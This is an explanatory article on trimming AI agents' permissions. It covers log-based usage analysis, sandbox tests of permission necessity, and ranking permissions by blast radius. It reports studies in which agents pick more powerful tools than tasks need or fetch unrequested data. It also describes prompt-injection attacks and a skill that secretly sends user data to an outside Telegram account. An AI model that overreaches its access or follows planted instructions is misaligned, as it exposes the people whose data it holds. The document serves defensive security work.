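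The study doesn't settle the question, because it measured whether calls matched, and two different calls can use the same permission. For example, an agent that searches by name in one run and by order number in the next uses the "read customer record" permission both times. Benchmark tasks also leave out the main source of variety in real work, which is that customers ask for different things.

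It seems safer to treat an agent like one of Sanders and Yue's human users until its own logs show otherwise. To check, a company can use the first 30 days of the support agent's 60-day log as the observation period and look for permissions that appear only in the last 30. If all seven used permissions had appeared by day 30, the agent's work looks fairly steady. If two of them first appeared on days 41 and 55, the company should expect the agent to start using others later.

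### What does a zero prove?

The support agent did not edit a customer record in 1,000 tasks. We can work out how often it might still need to. Let p be the probability that a task requires the permission, and assume that p is the same for every task and that the tasks are independent. The probability of seeing no use in n tasks is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is reasonably compatible with a zero, we set this probability to 5%:

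(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent never uses a permission in n tasks, the rule of three gives about 3/n as the upper limit on the true rate of use, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, a run of n tasks without a single use would happen less than 5% of the time. For 1,000 tasks the limit is 0.3%. The agent handles about 6,080 tasks a year at its current pace, so it could still need the permission in up to about 18 tasks a year.

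A busier agent wouldn't improve that yearly figure. It would have a lower limit per task but more tasks per year, and the two cancel out. The limit depends only on the length of the observation period:

| Days without use | Upper limit on tasks per year that need the permission |
|---:|---:|
| 30 | 37 |
| 60 | 18 |
| 90 | 12 |
| 400 | 3 |

An agent could therefore still need a permission about once a month even if a cloud tool reports it as unused for 90 days. Ruling out a need that arises more than once a year on average would take three years of logs with no recorded use.

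The task count, n, must include only tasks that ran after the agent received the permission. If the company granted "export all customers" on day 50, only about 167 tasks followed, and the limit is 1.8% instead of 0.3%. Tasks missing from the logs don't count either, so a company that kept a random 10% of its traces would have n = 100 and a limit of 3%.

The limit also applies to only one permission at a time, so five unused permissions give five chances to be wrong. To be 95% confident about all five together, we can allow each a 1% chance of error, which replaces the 3 with 4.6 and raises the limit to about 28 tasks a year. For the 81 unused permissions in the table-by-table count, the limit rises to about 45. Checking permissions in finer detail therefore requires more history as well as better logs.

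### Rare and seasonal needs

Suppose erasure requests arrive at random, twice a year on average. The probability that a 60-day period contains none is e^(−2 × 60/365), or 72%, so the "delete customer record" permission would appear unused in most 60-day logs. With 400 days of logs, the probability of no requests falls to 11%.

Seasonal work is worse because it breaks the assumption behind the rule of three. For example, the company might ask all its customers every January to check their details. If 300 of them replied with corrections over the next two weeks, the agent would need "edit customer record" for each one. Those edits would make up about 5% of its yearly tasks, some 16 times the 0.3% limit that we calculated from zero recorded uses.

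The calculation was correct, but its premise was false, because the probability that a task requires an edit is high for two weeks of the year and close to zero for the rest. If the 60 days of logs come from March and April, we should expect them to show no edits, and recording 10,000 tasks in those months instead of 1,000 would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. A 60-day period placed at random in the year has about a one in five chance of overlapping the two weeks, and a 90-day period still has a chance of under 30%.

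Smaller clusters weaken the rule in the same way. If a faulty delivery system produces 200 tickets in one afternoon, the agent does nearly the same task 200 times, and those tickets provide little more evidence about its other duties than one would.

The observation period should therefore cover at least one full cycle of the agent's work. For a support agent with yearly duties, that means more than a year of logs, which a company may not have if it launched the agent recently. AWS recommends that people review the automated findings because software can't tell whether upcoming work will require an unused permission. The reviewer needs to know the agent's work for the coming year, including month-end reports, tax deadlines, audits, sales and mailings. If the company launched the agent in March, the log has no activity from January yet, so only someone who knows about the January mailing can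 explain why the agent should keep a permission it has never used.

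## Does an agent need every permission it uses?

An agent may not need every permission it uses. The support agent queried the database in 150 of its 1,000 tasks, but the log doesn't show whether any of those tasks would have failed without the query.

An agent chooses its own tool calls, so it may try a tool to see what it returns, use a powerful tool when a weaker one would do, or fetch data nobody asked for. The log records all of these calls as ordinary use.

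### Picking a stronger tool than the task requires

An agent that has to check a user's calendar might choose a tool that can also read the user's emails and files, even though it has one that reads only the calendar. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) call this over-privileged tool selection in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*.

To measure how often this happens, the researchers built 544 simulated scenarios. Each has one task and six tools, three with ordinary permissions and three with broader ones, and any of the six can complete the task alone. Two language models checked this against the tools' descriptions, and human reviewers then discarded any scenario in which a tool with ordinary permissions was not enough. An agent that used a tool with broader permissions therefore didn't need them.

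The agents had up to five turns, and the weaker tools returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted a scenario against the agent if it used a stronger tool before trying every weaker one. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B did it in 64.9%, GPT-5.2 in 9.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2.6%.

The errors made GPT-5.2 much more likely to choose a stronger tool. It chose one straight away in only five scenarios, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. A powerful permission may therefore appear in a log only because a weaker tool was temporarily failing. An analyst can check the preceding steps in the trace, and if a weaker tool had just failed, the use is poor evidence that the agent needs the permission.

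Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce over-privileged selection. After such training, one Qwen model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged selection rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

Perhaps agents choose badly because nobody tells them which tools are powerful. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested this on eight models with the same 544 scenarios. They added a note to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". They also tried an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool, the note and instruction together, and an irrelevant note about response times. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model on which the privilege note had the largest effect:

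| What the agent received | Used a stronger tool before trying all the weaker ones | Used a stronger tool at any point | Finished without a stronger tool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Irrelevant note | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege note | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Privilege note and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

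The privilege note halved the figure in the first column but barely changed the other two, because it mostly delayed the use of a stronger tool. In one scenario, the agent had to publish an article. With neither the note nor the instruction, it tried one weaker tool, got an error and switched to a stronger one. With the note, it tried all three weaker tools, got an error from each and then used the same stronger tool. With both the note and the instruction, it retried the first weaker tool, and the retry worked.

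Every weaker tool in the benchmark works on the second call, so even the delayed uses were unnecessary. The second column is therefore the one that matters for log analysis. With nothing extra, the log would show the agent using a stronger permission in 77.2% of tasks, although none required it.

These rates are probably higher than a company would see, because every weaker tool failed on its first call and real tools are more reliable. When Parkinson and colleagues let every tool work immediately, Qwen3-8B used a stronger one in 8.1% of scenarios. They tested this only on the three small models they hosted themselves. Even with the errors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a stronger tool in only 7.9% of scenarios. But it often stopped after three errors and reported the problem, and it completed only 19.9% of the tasks.

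### Fetching more than the user asked for

An agent can also choose suitable tools but call more of them than the request needs. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 720 requests in eight areas that involve private data, such as banking and healthcare, with six tools in each area. The researchers determined the smallest set of tools that each request required when read literally. For example, a request for a checking account balance needs one call, but an agent might also fetch recent transactions, savings and card details.

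All seven models called more tools than required, averaging about 0.7 extra calls per request. The ratio of tools called to tools required ranged from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. DeepSeek-v3's low ratio doesn't clearly show that it avoided unnecessary calls, since it also missed required tools more often than any other model.

The wording of the request mattered most. The researchers wrote each request in precise, moderate and vague versions that all required the same tools. The models called almost exactly the right number of tools for the precise versions and 2.7 times as many as necessary for the vague ones. Customers who write to a support agent are often vague, so some of its 410 uses of "read billing history" may have been unnecessary.

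Half of the extra calls were exploratory ones, in which the agent looked up more information closely related to the request. In another 21%, the agent anticipated a later question. When Zhang and colleagues had people judge 340 extra calls, the judges considered 71.2% unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% wanted. The unwanted share was lower for vague requests, at 63.9%. A company that removed every permission behind an extra call would lose some help that its customers like.

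The researchers explain the behaviour as a choice between two errors. Let θ be the agent's estimate of the probability that the request requires a certain tool. Let c⁻ be the cost of leaving out a required tool and c⁺ the cost of an unnecessary call. Making the call has an expected cost of (1 − θ)c⁺, and skipping it has an expected cost of θc⁻. Making the call is cheaper when

θ > c⁺ / (c⁺ + c⁻)

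If leaving out a required tool is four times as bad as making an unnecessary call, the agent should call any tool that it considers more than 20% likely to be required. Up to four in five calls near that threshold will then be unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues offer this as an interpretation and don't claim that models make the calculation internally. The interpretation fits their finding that changing the randomness of the model's output made no measurable difference.

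In another of their experiments, the ratio fell to 0.96 when the prompt listed exactly the tools that the request required. When the list included extra tools, the agents used them, and the number of extra calls grew roughly in proportion to the number of extra tools. This suggests that if a company grants an agent permissions it doesn't need, the agent may use some of them, and reviewers may then keep those permissions because the log shows that they were used.

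An agent's sensible explanation for a call, such as a database query, is also weak evidence that it needed to make the call. On moderate and vague requests, telling agents to justify each planned call raised the ratio from 2.28 to 2.42, while telling them to delete unjustified calls from the plan lowered it to 1.74.

### Removing a permission and rerunning the task

An analyst can test whether an agent needs a permission by running the same task with and without it and comparing how often the agent succeeds. The runs take place in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the agent's environment that the analyst can reset after each one.

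Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, turn this into a measure of necessity. In words, a tool's necessity is the probability that the agent completes the task with the tool, minus the probability that it completes the task without it. In symbols:

N(t | τ, S) = Pr[Y = 1 | do(S allowed, t allowed), τ] − Pr[Y = 1 | do(S allowed, t removed), τ]

Here t is the tool, τ is the task, S is the set of other tools available, and Y = 1 means the agent completed the task. A value near 1 means the agent can't complete the task without the tool, and a value near 0 means it can.

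The "do" comes from the study of cause and effect and means that the experimenter sets the permissions instead of observing what happened. Suppose an analyst used the logs to compare tasks in which the agent queried the database with tasks in which it didn't. If the agent queries the database mainly when a ticket is difficult, a difference in success could be due to the difficulty. In the sandbox, the task stays the same and only the permission changes.

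Luo and colleagues applied the test to a simulated operations assistant with 47 tools. One of its frequent jobs was to find a failed software release in the deployment logs and file a bug report. They made 64 test runs for this job:

| Tool removed | Success rate | Necessity |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.93 | – |
| Read cloud file | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| Create issue | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| Run terminal command | no measurable change | about 0 |
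| Delete cloud file | no measurable change | about 0 |
| Send email | no measurable change | about 0 |

With all its tools available, the assistant used the terminal to search the logs in 31% of traces. An analyst who judged by frequency would have kept the terminal, which can do far more than search logs. Without it, the assistant read copies of the same logs with the cloud-file tool and still filed the report. With only 64 runs spread over several tools, a small drop in success could have gone unnoticed, but the difference in success between removing these tools and removing the two necessary ones is very large.

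### The accuracy and cost of the test

Testing every combination of permissions is impossible for most agents. The 47 tools can form 2⁴⁷ combinations, or about 140 trillion. *PRISM* runs a limited number of tests and trains a model on the outcomes to predict whether the agent would complete a given task with a given set of tools. It chooses tests where the model's prediction is least certain, and favours sets that are small or contain high-risk tools.

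Luo and colleagues compared the predictions with 5,312 known outcomes from three public benchmarks. Some outcomes came from removing one or two tools. Others came from sparse sets, which kept only 20% to 40% of the tools.

| Method | Accuracy, one or two tools removed | Accuracy, sparse sets | Sandbox runs per benchmark |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| How often the agent called the tool | 66.8% | 55.4% | 0 |
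| Asking the language model | 72.1% | 64.9% | 0 |
| Analysing how the tools connect | 76.4% | 66.2% | 0 |
| Testing randomly chosen sets (Shapley sampling) | 83.5% | 75.3% | 6,144 |
| *PRISM* | 88.7% | 81.4% | 512 |

The sparse column is more relevant to a company that wants to remove most of an agent's permissions. Call frequency scores 55.4% there, compared with 50% for random guessing. *PRISM* is much better but still wrong almost one time in five, so the company should test the agent with its final permissions before relying on it.

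The 512 runs took about 3.6 hours of sandbox time in total, but much less elapsed time because 32 sandboxes ran at once. Each benchmark has 76 to 165 tasks, so 512 runs is roughly three to seven per task. Doubling the runs to 1,024 helped little, raising accuracy on sparse sets only to 82.1%.

Policies based on these predictions also worked better. With the tools *PRISM* selected, agents completed 78.2% of tasks, compared with 79.4% with every tool, and an attacker who took over an agent could reach far fewer high-risk actions. When the researchers used call frequencies instead of sandbox tests and changed nothing else, completion fell to 69.5%. Judging tools by frequency can therefore remove ones the agent needs, as well as keep ones it doesn't.

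*PRISM* is a preprint, and no other group appears to have replicated its results. All the environments were simulated, and Luo and colleagues warn that real tools return more varied output, so an agent may need permissions in production that it didn't need in the sandbox. They used four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A newer model might complete a task without a tool that an older model needed, or it might use a different method that requires another permission. A company should therefore repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

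### Replaying a task without one action

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to agent skills, packages of instructions and scripts that people install to give an agent new abilities. One skill, "deep-work", tracks a user's working sessions. A user who asks for a graph of the last seven days expects the agent to read some local records and draw it. The skill also includes instructions to send the report to an outside Telegram account and collect details about the user's computer.

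*SkillScope* runs the skill once as written. It then removes or disables a single suspicious action and runs the skill again with the same request. A language model compares the two runs and judges whether the second kept the essential steps and side effects and still met the user's request. If it did, the action was unnecessary.

This test is more detailed than *PRISM*'s because it can remove the step that sends the report without removing the agent's access to the network. But it compares one pair of runs instead of two success rates, so ordinary variation between runs can look like an effect of the removal. The verdict also depends on the model used as the judge.

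*SkillScope* separately checks whether the user's request authorised the action, which *PRISM*'s formula leaves out. Suppose a customer asks the support agent for another customer's address. The agent can't do this without permission to read customer records, so a test based only on success would count the permission as necessary, even though the agent should never have done the task. *SkillScope* reports any action that was unauthorised or unnecessary.

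*SkillScope* identified overprivileged skills more accurately when it replayed tasks than when a language model judged the skills from their contents alone. On 200 hand-labelled skills, the version with replays flagged 101 as overprivileged, 95 of them correctly, and missed five. The version without replays flagged 107, 82 of them correctly, and missed 18.

Wu and colleagues then analysed 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and found overprivileged actions in 6,590, or almost 10%. Half of the labelled skills were overprivileged, a much higher share, so the tool could have produced more false alarms on the marketplace skills. The researchers therefore reviewed 300 of the flagged skills by hand and estimated that 94% of the findings were correct.

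### Testing the support agent's database query

To test whether the support agent needs "query database", the company starts with the 150 tasks in which the agent used it. It needs the original tickets, so it should copy them before the full inputs expire. It sets up a sandbox in which the customers' details are fictional, the email tool delivers nothing and the refund tool moves no money. It also has to define success so that a polite reply with the wrong delivery date counts as a failure.

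The agent then attempts each task four times, with and without the database query and with and without the customer records. The results might be:

| Read customer record | Query database | Tasks completed (of 150) |
|---|---|---:|
| Allowed | Allowed | 141 (94%) |
| Allowed | Removed | 140 (93%) |
| Removed | Allowed | 138 (92%) |
| Removed | Removed | 6 (4%) |

The agent used the query in 150 tasks. With customer records available, removing the query makes the agent fail only one of those tasks, so the query's necessity is 1/150, or about 0.007. The agent could almost always find the same facts in the customer's record.

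With one run per task, the margin of error on the difference is about 5.5 percentage points, so the true loss could be as high as nine tasks in 60 days. The company can reduce this uncertainty by repeating the runs and reading the traces of any tasks that failed only without the query. If those tasks fail just as often when the query is available, the company can treat the query as replaceable.

The last two rows show why S is in *PRISM*'s formula. When the agent already lacks customer records, removing the query reduces the completed tasks from 138 to 6, so the query's necessity is 132/150, or 0.88. An analyst who tested each permission separately would find that the agent could do without either one, but removing both would break almost every task.

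The company can also use a sandbox to test the agent on work that the logs don't contain. It could write a few erasure requests and some replies to its January mailing, and see which permissions the agent needs to handle them.

### When several permission sets would be enough

For these 150 tasks, the agent needs either customer records or the database query, not both. Least privilege means granting the smaller permission, and it's not obvious which one that is.

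One set of permissions is smaller than another if the second allows every operation the first does and at least one more. A set is minimal for a task if it is sufficient and no smaller set is. Two minimal sets can each allow an operation that the other doesn't, so neither is smaller. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) examined how often this happens with the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services.

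Xu found no single smallest set of permissions for 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's mail, files and other services. For Google, the figure was 3.2%. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the published tables, so these figures don't measure how often working agents have this problem.

Two Google permissions are both minimal for reading the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service:

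| Permission | Operations allowed | Services reached | Operations classed as changing data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| bigquery | 286 | 10 | 144 |
| cloud-platform.read-only | 565 | 27 | 61 |

A company worried about leaks might choose the first because it reaches fewer services. One worried about damage might choose the second because it can change less. (Xu infers changes mainly from the type of web request, which may be why a read-only permission has any.)

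A vendor's risk rating may not distinguish broad permissions from narrow ones. Microsoft gives the same privilege level to two permissions that are each minimal for the same task, although one reaches 355 endpoints (addresses at which a program can request an operation) and the other reaches 11.

Leaving the choice to a model is not a good solution either. Across 1,708 decisions, Xu asked six leading models to choose the permissions that granted the least additional authority. They picked a minimal set 99.0% of the time. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was no worse on any of Xu's four risk measures and better on at least one. The measures were the number of operations, the number that change data, the number of services, and access to administrative functions.

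Xu recommends showing the alternatives to the person who approves the permissions. Similarly, *PRISM* produced four alternative permission sets for the operations assistant, including one that let it comment on issues instead of creating them. An administrator then chose the set that best fitted the team's conventions.

Suppose further tests show that the database query could replace customer records in all 780 tasks that used them. The company could then keep either permission. Customer records might include scanned identity documents that aren't in the database, while the query can reach 40 tables and return thousands of customers' details in one call. A company that mainly fears exposing identity documents could reasonably keep the query. This company is more worried that a planted instruction could make the agent leak its whole customer list, so it keeps "read customer record" and removes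 "query database".

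## Which permissions and actions should be dealt with first?

A review of many agents can produce more findings than a company can act on at once, so the company should start with the permissions that could do the most damage. The support agent's five unused permissions, for example, range from editing one customer's details to exporting every customer's. Neither call counts nor the number of unused permissions measures how much damage a permission could do.

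### Why counts give the wrong order

If an analyst sorts the support agent's permissions by use, "read ticket" comes first and the five unused ones, including "export all customers" and "create API key", tie for last. Reversing the list doesn't help much, because the five still tie and "reply to ticket", which can send customers' details out of the company, drops almost to the bottom.

Comparing agents by their number of unused permissions has the same fault. An agent with 80 unused permissions to read product manuals would rank above one with a single unused permission to transfer money. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) criticizes plain counts for treating transferring funds and updating an event as equally severe, and also reports a weighted total in which an irreversible high-risk tool counts four times as much as a reversible medium-risk one.

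Adding up weights can still rank an agent with many low-risk tools above one with a few dangerous tools. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives a tool a weight of 0.5 if it only reads internal data, 1 if it reads from an outside service, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes and 5 if it makes irreversible ones, such as wire transfers. An agent with 60 tools for reading internal data would then score 30, and an agent with five tools for irreversible transfers 25. The paper therefore limits how much the number of tools can add to an agent's score. A simpler solution is to compare agents by their most dangerous permission and use the count only to break ties.

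### Microsoft's Permission Creep Index

The Permission Creep Index, a score Microsoft once sold, took some account of harm. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions (FAQs)* says the index compared the permissions granted to an account with those it used, and was meant to measure how much damage the account could do. It covered the cloud accounts of both people and software.

The index ran from 0 to 100. According to Microsoft's *View key statistics and data about your authorization system*, it combined an account's unused high-risk permissions with the number of resources the account could reach. High-risk permissions included those for changing or deleting information. A score of 68 or more was high, and 33 or less was low.

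The index was better than a plain count, but it would work poorly for agents. An account that used all its permissions and reached few resources got a low score, even if one of those permissions let it send customers' data to strangers. The index also did not factor in whether outsiders could write the text that an agent reads.

The index belonged to Microsoft Entra Permissions Management, which Microsoft retired in November 2025. When Dadzie announced the retirement that April, he said customers could keep using the index in Defender for Cloud, and he recommended the vendor Delinea to those who needed more. In December, Microsoft announced it would also drop the index from Defender for Cloud. It said the new activity-based rules would give clearer guidance, but offered no evidence about how well the index had ranked accounts.

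### What to weigh

Newer proposals for agents consider more than unused permissions and reach. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), a proposed format for listing an agent's parts and powers, scores an agent on six factors: its autonomy, its riskiest tool, the sensitivity of its data, its exposure to the outside, its persistent memory, and the weakness of the controls on it. Controls count as weaker if, for example, a high-risk tool doesn't require approval. The score is meant for sorting agents and doesn't replace expert review.

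Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also puts exposure first in *Zero risk isn't the job*, its guide for heads of security. The guide's first question is what untrusted content an agent takes in, meaning anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter. According to the guide, an agent that takes in none has close to zero agent-specific risk. This seems too strong, because agents also do harm by mistake, but exposure to outside text should still move a permission up the list.

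Five factors cover most of what a ranking needs. The logs supply part of the evidence for each.

| Factor | What the logs can supply | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The largest refund, or the number of records a call returned | What a leak or a wrong deletion would cost |
| Reversibility | Past cancellations and restored records | Whether a backup exists and would work |
| Exposure to outside text | What the agent had read before it acted | Who could have written that text |
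| Existing checks | Approvals, blocked calls and the rule in force | Whether approvers look carefully before they agree |
| Reach | The resources touched, and the values passed on to other tools | Which resources and combinations matter most |

The logs help least with unused permissions. If an agent has permission to export records but has never done so, the logs can't show how many records an export would include or where the file would go. The analyst has to get this information from the policy, the tool's documentation and the people who run the system.

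There is no agreed formula for combining the five factors. A reasonable approach is to sort by harm and reversibility first, then use the other three factors to order permissions that could do similar damage. Harm deserves priority because it varies so much, from one wrong refund to a leak of the whole customer list.

For the support agent, exposure doesn't change the order. Every task begins with a ticket, so an outsider's text could influence the use of any of the 12 permissions. Exposure is more useful for comparing the support agent with an agent that reads only internal reports.

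### Scoring by fixed categories

A company with thousands of tools may not have time to judge each one in detail, but it can sort them into a few fixed categories. For two of the benchmarks used to test *PRISM*, Luo and colleagues had two people with a security background label each tool as reading, writing, sending data out or executing. Tools in the last three categories counted as high-risk. The two people's labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so people can apply these categories fairly consistently.

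The drawback is that this groups very different actions together. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute, sorted 177,436 publicly listed agent tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that act on the outside world. Tools that act, such as those for editing files, sending emails and steering drones, rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. A category that covers most of what agents do doesn't help a company decide where to start, so Stein also used a database of occupations to rate how consequential each tool's task was. Most of the tools that act supported medium-stakes work like editing files, but some handled financial transactions.

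Categories can also make reading data look safer than it is. *Recursive Governance* gives the lowest weights to tools that read internal data. For the support agent, that data would include the customer records and database, which an attacker would want to steal.

### Scoring by language models

A language model can take into account details that a fixed category leaves out, if it is given them. In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026), three models rate each tool from 1 to 5 by the scope of its effects, their reversibility and the sensitivity of the data. The models are given only the tool's name and description, so their ratings couldn't reflect this company's $100 limit on refunds or the fact that anyone can write a ticket.

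Scoring logged calls gives the model more information. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) did this with 998,481 tool calls, sampled at random from customers' use of Claude through its public API. Claude read each call with its context, such as the preceding conversation, and estimated its risk from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (substantial harm possible). The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores in each group.

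| Group of tool calls | Average risk |
|---|---:|
| Build hidden ways to steal API keys, disguised as normal features | 6.0 |
| Move containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 |
| Retrieve patients' medical records | 4.4 |
| Test security by gaining extra privileges and stealing credentials | 3.3 |
| Trade cryptocurrency automatically | 2.2 |
| Send meeting reminders | 1.7 |

The order is mostly plausible, but it's odd that trading cryptocurrency scores only half a point more than sending reminders. It's also unclear why two groups that both involve stealing credentials are 2.7 points apart. Many of the riskiest calls were probably security tests, and Anthropic couldn't tell tests from real use or check whether the trades happened.

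Anthropic treats the scores as "comparative indicators rather than precise measurements". It gave Claude no strict criteria for each level, so that the model could consider dangers the researchers hadn't foreseen. The scores are therefore better for comparing actions with each other than for setting a cutoff, such as requiring approval for every action above 5. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading customers' calls to check the scores, but they compared Claude's classifications with internal data where possible. In those comparisons, Claude often classified actions as having human involvement when they had none. A ranking that relied on such a model to identify which actions people already supervise could therefore place some unsupervised actions too low.

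The study found that only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, and gave emailing a customer as an example. That average is a poor guide to any particular agent, since almost half the calls came from software engineering. In the support agent's table, replies and emails make up 975 of the 3,377 permission uses, or 29%.

Other studies report high agreement between model and human risk ratings, but the figures are weaker evidence of reliability than they appear. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), people and a model rated the risk of agents' tool calls from 0 (likely severe) to 3 (certainly none), and 96.7% of the model's ratings were within one point of the human ones. A model that answered 2 every time would be within one point of every human rating except 0, so it could do well on this measure while missing all the most dangerous calls, if they were rare.

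*AURA-Eval* (2026) had three models each judge the same agent behaviour three times. A model's three verdicts all matched in 86.6% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the model and the question. The models were consistent, but they could still have repeated the same mistakes.

A company can still use a model to roughly sort a long list, as long as people review everything near the top. They should also check a sample from the bottom, because otherwise they would miss dangerous permissions that the model rated as safe.

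### Permissions that are dangerous together

Scoring permissions one at a time misses some of the worst risks. *ToolGuardian* (2026), a system for enforcing rules on agents' tools, gives the example of an agent with two harmless-looking tools, one that reads database records and one that updates GitHub projects. The system checks each tool before admitting it and rejects any that both reads sensitive data and communicates with the outside, but it admits these two because neither does both.

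An agent that can both read the database and update the project can copy private records into a project update. *ToolGuardian* blocks this only when the agent tries it, because the danger depends on the order of the calls. If the agent updated the project first and then read the database, nothing would leak unless it made another update afterwards.

Similarly, the support agent can use "read customer record" and "reply to ticket" together to send one customer's details to another.

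### Blast radius

To find such combinations among dozens of tools, an analyst can draw the tools as points and add an arrow wherever the output of one could become the input of another. The blast radius is the share of high-risk actions that an attacker can reach along these arrows after taking over one point. Luo and colleagues define it for *PRISM* as follows:

BR(m, e) = |Reach(e, m) ∩ H| / |H|

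Here m is the set of tools granted to the agent, and e is the entry point, the tool through which the attacker gets in. Reach(e, m) is the set of granted tools the attacker can reach from e, and H is the set of high-risk tools. The vertical bars mean the number of tools in a set. If the attacker can reach five of 20 high-risk tools, the blast radius is 5/20, or 25%.

*PRISM* adds an arrow from tool A to tool B under either of two rules. The type rule applies if something A returns has the same data type as an input B requires, such as an email address. The analyst can apply this rule before the agent has run, because the tools' published descriptions list the types.

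The value rule uses records of what the agent did in test runs with every tool available. *PRISM* adds an arrow if text that A returned later appears in an input to B often enough. This catches cases such as the agent reading a password in a file and using it to log in elsewhere. A company could do the same with its own traces if it keeps the inputs and results of each call. But an unused permission has no calls to trace, so its arrows have to come from the type rule.

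An attacker's reach can vary greatly with the entry point, so *PRISM* models the problem as a game in which the company chooses the agent's tools and the attacker then picks the entry point with the greatest reach. The company's best choice is the set of tools with the smallest worst-case blast radius that still lets the agent complete enough of its tasks.

### How much the blast radius can shrink

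Luo and colleagues compared *PRISM* with other ways of choosing tools on three simulated benchmarks. Two of these methods used role mining, which groups permissions into roles based on records of past calls. Another was Progent, which enforces written rules about what an agent may do.

| Method | Average number of tools available | Tasks completed | Blast radius |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full access | 45.7 | 79.4% | 100% |
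| Role mining | 21.4 | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| Role mining that tolerates errors in the records | 19.0 | 67.8% | 61.7% |
| Progent with hand-written policies | 14.0 | 76.3% | 33.8% |
| *PRISM* without its attacker model | – | 77.8% | 27.3% |
| *PRISM* | 9.9 | 78.2% | 15.9% |

The number of permissions is a poor measure of danger. In the two role-mining rows, the second method granted fewer tools than the first but had a larger blast radius. Both methods relied on call records, so they kept high-risk tools that the agent called often.

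Leaving out the attacker model raised *PRISM*'s blast radius from 15.9% to 27.3% but barely changed the share of tasks completed. Two sets of tools can therefore be almost equally useful to the agent but differ a lot in what an attacker could do with them.

For the operations assistant that files bug reports, 21 of the 47 tools were high-risk. With *PRISM*'s choice of tools, an attacker who planted instructions in a deployment log could reach only the tool for creating issues, a blast radius of 1/21, or about 5%. GuardAgent, a system that checks actions while an agent runs, left the assistant able to post messages in Slack. The task didn't require Slack access, which gave an attacker a way to send data out.

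*PRISM*'s advantage may well be smaller outside these tests. It chooses tools to minimise the blast radius and is then judged by the same measure. Its developers also wrote the Progent policies, following Progent's documentation, and an experienced Progent user might have written stricter ones.

An experiment with 486 prompt-injection attacks is more convincing because it measured what the agents did. Agents took at least one high-risk action in 58.2% of attacks with full access, 20.5% with Progent and 6.1% with *PRISM*. Most of the attacks that still succeeded were in tasks that required permission to change something.

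Luo and colleagues also tested the arrows on 200 random combinations of granted tools and entry point. The predicted reach included 93.8% of the tools that were actually reachable and an average of 0.7 tools that weren't. Most of these false alarms came from the type rule. For example, a customer's city and a file name are both text, but nobody would use one as the other.

The researchers found seven links that the value rule missed because it looks for identical text. In all seven, the agent passed on a credential in different words. For example, if a file says that the password is the company's name followed by the year, the agent can work it out even though the password itself never appears in the file.

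An attacker may not need an arrow, because a planted instruction can supply the input itself, such as the address where the agent should send a file. A cautious company should therefore assume that an attacker can reach every high-risk permission it has granted, and use the arrows mainly to find dangerous combinations.

### Ranking the support agent's permissions

Eight of the support agent's 12 permissions are high-risk if we count every permission to change something or send something out, as Luo and colleagues' annotators did. They are the five unused ones, "issue refund", "email any address" and "reply to ticket". Sorting them by harm and reversibility, and then by the other factors, might give this order:

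| Rank | Permission | Tasks that used it | What misuse could do | Can the company undo it? |
|---:|---|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Export all customers | 0 | Leak every customer's details | No |
| 2 | Create API key | 0 | Give an outsider lasting access | It can cancel the key, but can't undo what the outsider did with it |
| 3 | Write to database | 0 | Corrupt any of 40 tables | Only from a backup |
| 4 | Email any address | 35 | Send customers' details to a stranger | No |
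| 5 | Reply to ticket | 940 | Send one customer's details to another | No |
| 6 | Delete customer record | 0 | Lose a customer's record | Only from a backup |
| 7 | Edit customer record | 0 | Change a customer's contact details | Yes, if the system keeps the old ones |
| 8 | Issue refund | 62 | Lose up to $100 per refund | Sometimes |

Only the third column comes from the logs. The rest depends on facts about the company, so another company might need a different order. A company without working backups should probably put "write to database" first. If customers could reset their passwords by email, "edit customer record" should move up, because an attacker could get the agent to replace a customer's email address with his own and then take over the account. Refunds are last because a rule already limits each one to less than $100, but an attacker could still cost the company $19,800 by obtaining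 200 refunds of $99.

The unused permissions are the easiest to deal with, since removing them doesn't interrupt any of the work recorded in the logs. The company keeps "delete customer record" for erasure requests and removes the other four. It will have to restore "edit customer record" to make the corrections that follow its January mailing.

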